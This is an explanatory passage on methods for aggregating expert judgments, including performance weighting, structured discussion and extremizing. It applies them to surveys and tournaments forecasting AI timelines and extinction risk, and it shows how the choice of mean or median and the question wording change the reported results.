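Few studies compare the Classical Model directly with discussion. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) did so in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, while preparing a clinical trial of a new diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. In SHELF, the full framework for the Sheffield method, experts state their own distributions before they agree on one for the group. The panel had three consultant neurologists and neurophysiologists, two of whom had helped write the trial's grant application.

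The experts answered ten seed questions alone, then saw the anonymous answers and discussed each question using the SHELF protocol. For the Classical Model, the researchers predicted each answer by weighting the experts according to their performance on the other nine questions.

| Method | Squared error of the median (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
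|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Classical Model | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

The Classical Model had the most accurate medians, and SHELF did better on the two measures that score the whole distribution. With only three experts and ten questions, these differences could easily be due to chance. SHELF also had an advantage because the experts were answering for the second time and had a facilitator to clarify the questions.

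The methods' treatment of Expert 1 is more informative than their scores. Expert 1's answers differed greatly from the others' on the four questions that asked for a number of people per 100,000 instead of a percentage. The Classical Model gave Expert 1 no weight, but without those four questions it would have given Expert 1 the largest weight, 45%. Under SHELF, the experts discussed the same questions and their views moved closer together. On two other questions, all three experts had overestimated the answer, but discussion led them to reconsider the time period in the question, and their shared estimate improved. A formula could not have corrected that mistake, because they all shared it.

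### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is designed to keep this benefit of discussion without requiring experts to agree. Experts first research a question and privately give a lowest, highest and best estimate of the probability. They then see one another's estimates and reasons and discuss the differences with a facilitator, who encourages them to consider why the opposite might happen. Each expert then gives a second estimate anonymously, and the organizers combine these with a formula. Unlike Delphi, IDEA lets experts question each other directly.

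The IDEA protocol's developers tested it in a forecasting tournament that the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based teams forecast hundreds of geopolitical, economic and military events, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2018) analyzed the answers of 150 IDEA participants, who ranged from self-taught individuals to intelligence analysts and worked on 155 questions in groups of about ten.

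Most participants had better Brier scores after discussion than before. Those who commented more, shared more sources and read more of what others shared also tended to score better. There was no control group that answered twice without discussion, so Hanea and colleagues could not rule out that people improved just by thinking again. The most active participants may also have been more diligent or knowledgeable to begin with. Participants became more confident after discussion too, but the more confident ones, who gave narrower ranges, did not reliably have better Brier scores.

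Weighting added little. From the third year, the organizers grouped the previous year's best participants together without telling them. This group did better than the others, but not significantly. In 2013–14, the only year with enough data, applying Cooke's weights within the group improved its score slightly. This gain was not significant either, and Hanea and colleagues measured it on the same questions they used to set the weights.

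### The Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania, won the IARPA tournament. The project provides some of the best evidence on discussion because it randomly assigned volunteers to forecast alone or in online teams. Team members could share information, explain their forecasts and criticize one another's reasoning, but they did not have to agree. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) found in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that teams were more accurate than people forecasting alone, and that people trained in probability were more accurate than those without training.

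Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report in *Forecasting Tournaments* that forecasters who collaborated did roughly 10% better than those who worked alone. Formulas that gave more weight to stronger forecasters and then extremized the result did about 35% better than an unweighted average. The two percentages have different baselines, so they can't be compared directly. The 35% figure also combines the effects of weighting and extremizing without separating them.

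*Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* disputes the team result. It reanalyzed the data with a statistical model of each forecaster's underlying ability and reached different conclusions after controlling for other variables. Such controls can matter because participants could revise their forecasts, and forecasting usually gets easier as the deadline approaches. If teams encouraged people to update more often, their scores could improve without better judgment.

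There is stronger evidence that some people forecast consistently better than others. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants on 199 events and found that skill was surprisingly consistent over time. The project called the top 2% of forecasters from the first year superforecasters and put them in elite teams. These teams did very well, but their results reflect both selection and collaboration.

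### When extremizing helps

The project's formulas extremized because averages are too cautious when forecasters have separate evidence, as in the coin-toss example. The usual method multiplies the average log-odds by a factor $a$ greater than one:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{ext}}}{1-p_{\text{ext}}}=a\times\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

With a factor of 2, an average of 70% becomes about 84%, and an average of 30% becomes about 16%.

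Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each finds evidence that justifies 70%. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, together they justify 84%, which is the result of extremizing the average forecast by doubling its log-odds. With $n$ such forecasters, the average log-odds should be multiplied by $n$. But if both forecasters read the same article, 70% is already right, and extremizing to 84% makes the expected Brier score worse by about 0.02. Failing to extremize when the evidence is independent makes the score worse by the same amount.

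In most panels, members share some of their evidence and hold some privately. Discussion turns private evidence into shared evidence, so the analyst should extremize less after it. Teams could therefore get part of the benefit of discussion by extremizing their members' separate forecasts instead.

The formula above also assumes that forecasters would say 50% if they had no evidence. If similar events happen only 20% of the time, an average of 40% means that the evidence favors the event. Doubling the log-odds would still lower the forecast to 31%, while doubling the distance from 20% on the log-odds scale would raise it to 64%. Analysts often don't know which starting probability to use.

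*Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared 21 formulas for combining forecasts on three sets of data. One came from a workshop where 25 participants judged whether 25 findings in social and behavioral science had held up when other researchers repeated the studies. The others came from the IDEA groups and the Good Judgment Project. The researchers drew random groups of ten forecasts on 304 events from the project's data, and could apply only six of the formulas to them.

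An extremized average was among the best on at least three of the four performance measures in every dataset, while the simple average was among the worst on at least two. But the differences were small, with average Brier scores ranging from 0.11 to 0.15 in the workshop data, from 0.09 to 0.10 for the IDEA groups and from 0.06 to 0.08 for the Good Judgment Project. The researchers also tuned the extremized average to the outcomes of the same questions, which gave it an unfair advantage. The extremizing was very strong for the workshop data, turning 70% into about 94%.

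Extremizing worked partly because the simple average was on the correct side of 50% for more than 84% of the questions. Hanea and colleagues warn that extremizing does badly when the average is often on the wrong side. For example, if a panel gives an event a 40% chance and it happens, lowering the forecast to 31% increases the squared error from 0.36 to 0.48.

Most of the other formulas weighted participants by signs of skill that don't require a track record, such as narrower ranges, more varied reasons or a higher score on a quiz about research methods. Hanea and colleagues tried these because measuring skill at forecasting yes-or-no events takes many more seed questions than measuring skill at estimating quantities. Weights based on the width of participants' ranges did fairly well, but the researchers could not conclude that using these signs was worth the extra work for participants.

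## How surveys on AI timelines and risk combine their answers

Analysts need known outcomes to set performance weights or decide how far to extremize, and the biggest questions about AI have none yet. Organizers of AI surveys therefore mostly report plain means and medians. The choice between mean and median can change the reported result a lot, and so can the wording of the question.

### How 2,778 answers became one date

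The best-known AI timeline comes from a formula alone. In fall 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those they contacted. They asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The headline answer was a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, it had been 2060. The researchers calculated the date in four steps:

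1. Each respondent gave three points on a timeline. Half of them named the years by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the probability of reaching the milestone within 10, 20 and 40 years.
2. The researchers fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each respondent's three points. Its height $F_i(t)$ is respondent $i$'s approximate probability that the milestone will arrive by year $t$.
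3. They averaged the heights of all $n$ curves at each year:

$$\bar{F}(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t).$$

4. They found the year in which the average curve crosses 50%.

The third step is an equal-weight linear pool, which averages the researchers' probability curves. The year 2047 is therefore when the averaged curve reaches 50%, not the median researcher's answer, although *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports it as a median estimate.

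Adamczewski reanalysed the same data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it often misses one of the three points. One respondent gave a 90% probability within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Using curves that passed through all three points, however, barely changed the pooled result.

The choice of pooling method mattered much more. Adamczewski took the median of the researchers' probabilities at each year instead of the mean. A minority with high probabilities lifts the mean above the median in early years, and a minority of doubters pulls it below in distant years, so the median curve starts lower and rises more steeply. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reported a similar result for an earlier survey, where a method based on medians gave a steeper timeline than averaging probabilities.

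The logarithmic pool failed because, for nearly every year, many of the fitted curves were practically at 0 or 1, which forced the pool to 0 or 1 as well. Adamczewski could make it work by capping extreme probabilities, but the result then depended heavily on the cap.

Wording also had a large effect. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years reached 50% after 34 years, and those who gave years for fixed probabilities reached it after 17. Grace and colleagues didn't know which format was more accurate, so they weighted the two equally. They also asked other respondents when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Machines should be able to do that at about the same time as they can do every task, but the pooled date was 2116.

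Adamczewski combined the task and occupation answers into one median curve:

| Milestone and formula | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean (Adamczewski's recalculation) | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and occupations together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Grace and colleagues needed no curves for extinction risk, because each respondent gave a probability. When they asked about AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the mean answer was 16.2% and the median was 5%. The gap between the mean and the median is almost the same as in the five-expert example and has the same cause. When they limited the question to the next 100 years, the mean was 14.4% and the median was 5%.

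A third version of the question covered only extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. That is one of the outcomes included in the first question, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet the estimates were higher, with a mean of 19.4% and a median of 10%. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but no formula applied to either set of answers can remove the discrepancy. Grace and colleagues also cite a study of college graduates whose estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when participants first saw the odds of other rare events.

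### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Repeated surveys of the same people can at least keep the wording constant. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. It usually reports medians but uses means for some questions. For example, panelists divided 100% among possible levels of AI's impact on society by 2040, and the institute averaged their answers. The means of such answers add to 100%, while the medians may not.

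The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's latest forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much as human labor. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% probability that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' medians were 80% and 2047.

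Someone who held exactly the median views would give AGI by 2050 a probability of 40% (half of 80%), not 50%, and would reach 50% some time between 2050 and 2065. The 40% is only a rough guide to the panel's opinion. To get the true median, the institute would have to multiply each expert's two answers and then take the median of the products.

The panel also forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. In late summer 2025, the experts' median probabilities were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). The middle half of the answers for 2040 ran from about 30% to 81%.

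AI has since produced solutions to two of the seven. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that the first, in September 2026, was for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd noted in October that formal validation could take several years. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI). The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

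Even so, the 2027 forecast will almost certainly resolve as "no". The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains the criteria. The Clay Institute must recognize the solution, which requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. If AI only assisted, five specialists would also have to agree that its contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. Even if the two years began with the earlier of the two solutions, they would end in September 2028. The only prize awarded so far, for the Poincaré conjecture, came more than seven years after publication. A similar delay would also rule out 2030.

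An expert who gave 10% for 2027 will therefore get an excellent squared error of 0.01. An expert who correctly foresaw an AI proof in 2026 but overlooked the waiting period and gave 90% will get 0.81. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the interview, read the rules and gave 2% for 2027. He warned that when people interpret a question differently, "you might get 100 people forecasting 100 different questions". The panel's median combines views about mathematics with views about the Clay Institute's procedures, and readers can't tell from the median alone how much of each it contains.

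Grace and colleagues had asked only when AI could feasibly solve such a problem, with no waiting period. Their pooled curve reached 50% after 27 years, in about 2050. AI Impacts, which ran that survey, repeated it in 2024 and described the new round in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Todd puts the median estimate in that round at about 2054.

### Four months of argument

Discussion might have resolved such misunderstandings. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts on various threats spent four months forecasting and debating, with rewards for accuracy and persuasive reasoning. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and later in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's forecasts and arguments and could revise their own forecasts again.

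Karger and colleagues reported in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) that the experts' final median probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Neither group had changed the other's forecasts much.

The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller, more focused exchange between 11 people who were skeptical about AI risk, mostly superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it, all experts. Participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that the groups stayed far apart, with a median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 of 0.12% among the skeptics and 20% among the concerned. Participants expected one of the best questions they found to narrow that gap by only about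 one percentage point.

The exchange showed what combining the forecasts with a formula would not have, that much of the disagreement was about how soon things could go badly wrong and what kind of harm to expect. Over the next thousand years, the groups' medians were 30% and 40% for severe harm from AI, a broader category that included major population decline and very low well-being.

A formula can still produce a single number for 2100, but that number is hard to interpret. The equal-weight linear pool of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, and the logarithmic pool is about 1.7%. Dietrich and List's argument for geometric averaging among people who share the same information seems to support 1.7% after such a long exchange. But that choice assumes the skeptics had good reason to go as low as 0.12%. If they were overconfident, the logarithmic pool gives their forecast far too much weight.

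### A Delphi panel on 24 risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used written exchange instead. They recruited 272 experts for a three-round Delphi between September and November 2025, and 214 completed every round. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. In the second and third rounds, the forms already contained the experts' previous answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave those answers unchanged.

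The researchers set a strict test of consensus for some questions, such as who was responsible for each risk. At least 90% of answers had to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% had to match the median exactly. They reported the panel's means for the severity forecasts without applying this test. The highest mean probability of catastrophic harm was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, assuming that governments and companies took no additional precautions. With practical, cost-effective precautions, it fell to 12%.

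The panel's mean of 21.5% had a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. This interval describes uncertainty about the mean, and the experts' individual answers can be much further apart. A panel in which everyone says 21.5% has the same mean as one in which four-fifths say 5% and the rest say 87.5%. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe is.

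Some of this disagreement may come from the definition of "catastrophic", which could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to things like democracy or privacy. An expert who thinks mainly of financial losses could reasonably give a much higher number than one who thinks mainly of deaths.

Saeri and colleagues conclude that the Delphi method "exposes rather than resolves" such disagreements. They suggest that adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together on their dispute, might resolve them. The skeptics and the concerned group tried this in their exchange, but it mostly failed to resolve their disagreement.

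Researchers have also tried other forms of interaction when estimating risks from AI-enabled cyberattacks. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray et al., 2025) used the IDEA protocol to have experts turn AI systems' scores on a hacking test into probabilities for a risk model. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) replaced the experts with language models in different specialist roles, which shared reasons and revised their estimates. The panels' estimates had correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 with known benchmark results. That is a good sign, but estimates that were all double the true values would still correlate perfectly. Copies of one model are also likely to share errors, so adding more of them may contribute little.

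### What outcomes have shown so far

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Superforecasters and domain experts had both underestimated AI progress. Across three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts had given them 24.6%. For AI's gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025, the probabilities were 2.3% and 8.6%, respectively.

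The tournament also provides evidence for pooling. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, although it didn't beat extending current trends. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture.

These scores do little to settle who is right about extinction. Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk, so performance weights based on those questions would not clearly favor either camp. Weights based only on the four AI questions would favor the experts, but rapid progress in AI helped decide all four, so they are much less informative than four independent tests. Predicting benchmark scores is also a different skill from predicting what powerful AI will do to people.

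Todd found the same bias in newer forecasts, including the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by then. A median protects against a few extreme answers, but it cannot correct an error that nearly everyone makes in the same direction. An analyst could shift all AI forecasts toward faster progress, but a correction based on 18 months of benchmarks and revenue may not apply to forecasts for dates like 2050.

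More questions will resolve in 2030, and some could be informative. The tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1%, and domain experts put it at 9%. Under Raiffa's rule for updating the weights in a linear pool, a "yes" would shift equal weights to 90–10 in favor of the experts, while a "no" would shift them only to 52–48 in favor of the superforecasters.

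### One number or the spread of opinion

Adamczewski argues that analysts should show how much experts disagree. In the reanalysis, the median probability of full automation by 2048 was 20%, but the middle half of answers ranged from 1% to 60%. Adamczewski was very confident that showing this range was an improvement, but had very little confidence that the median was a better summary than the mean.

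A single number can also hide a split between two groups. Saeri and colleagues cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for a roughly 3% chance of extinction from AI this century, but that was the experts' median, about eight times the superforecasters' median.

A range can be ambiguous, because it may reflect disagreement between experts or each expert's own uncertainty. The Forecasting Research Institute found that disagreement between experts accounted for 46% of the variance in the pooled forecast of AI's share of US electricity use in 2040, and the experts' own uncertainty accounted for the other 54%.

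Someone still has to decide what to do about each risk. Saeri and colleagues note that the risk-management standard ISO 31000 recommends ranking risks by likelihood multiplied by impact, which requires a single likelihood for each risk. The choice of average can also change a decision. A precaution that would eliminate a risk and costs 10% of the loss it would prevent is worth buying if the likelihood of that loss is above 10%. Based on the answers to Grace and colleagues' first extinction question, it would be worth buying if the buyer used the mean (16.2%) but not the median (5%).

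For a decision-maker who wants to minimize expected loss and considers every respondent equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct choice, because expected loss rises in proportion to the probability. The median would be the same whether the people above it said 10% or 90%. But the mean is reliable only if those high answers are, and a decision-maker who sees only 16.2% cannot tell how much it depends on them. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, as has Adamczewski, so decision-makers can try several formulas and check whether the choice of formula affects their decision.
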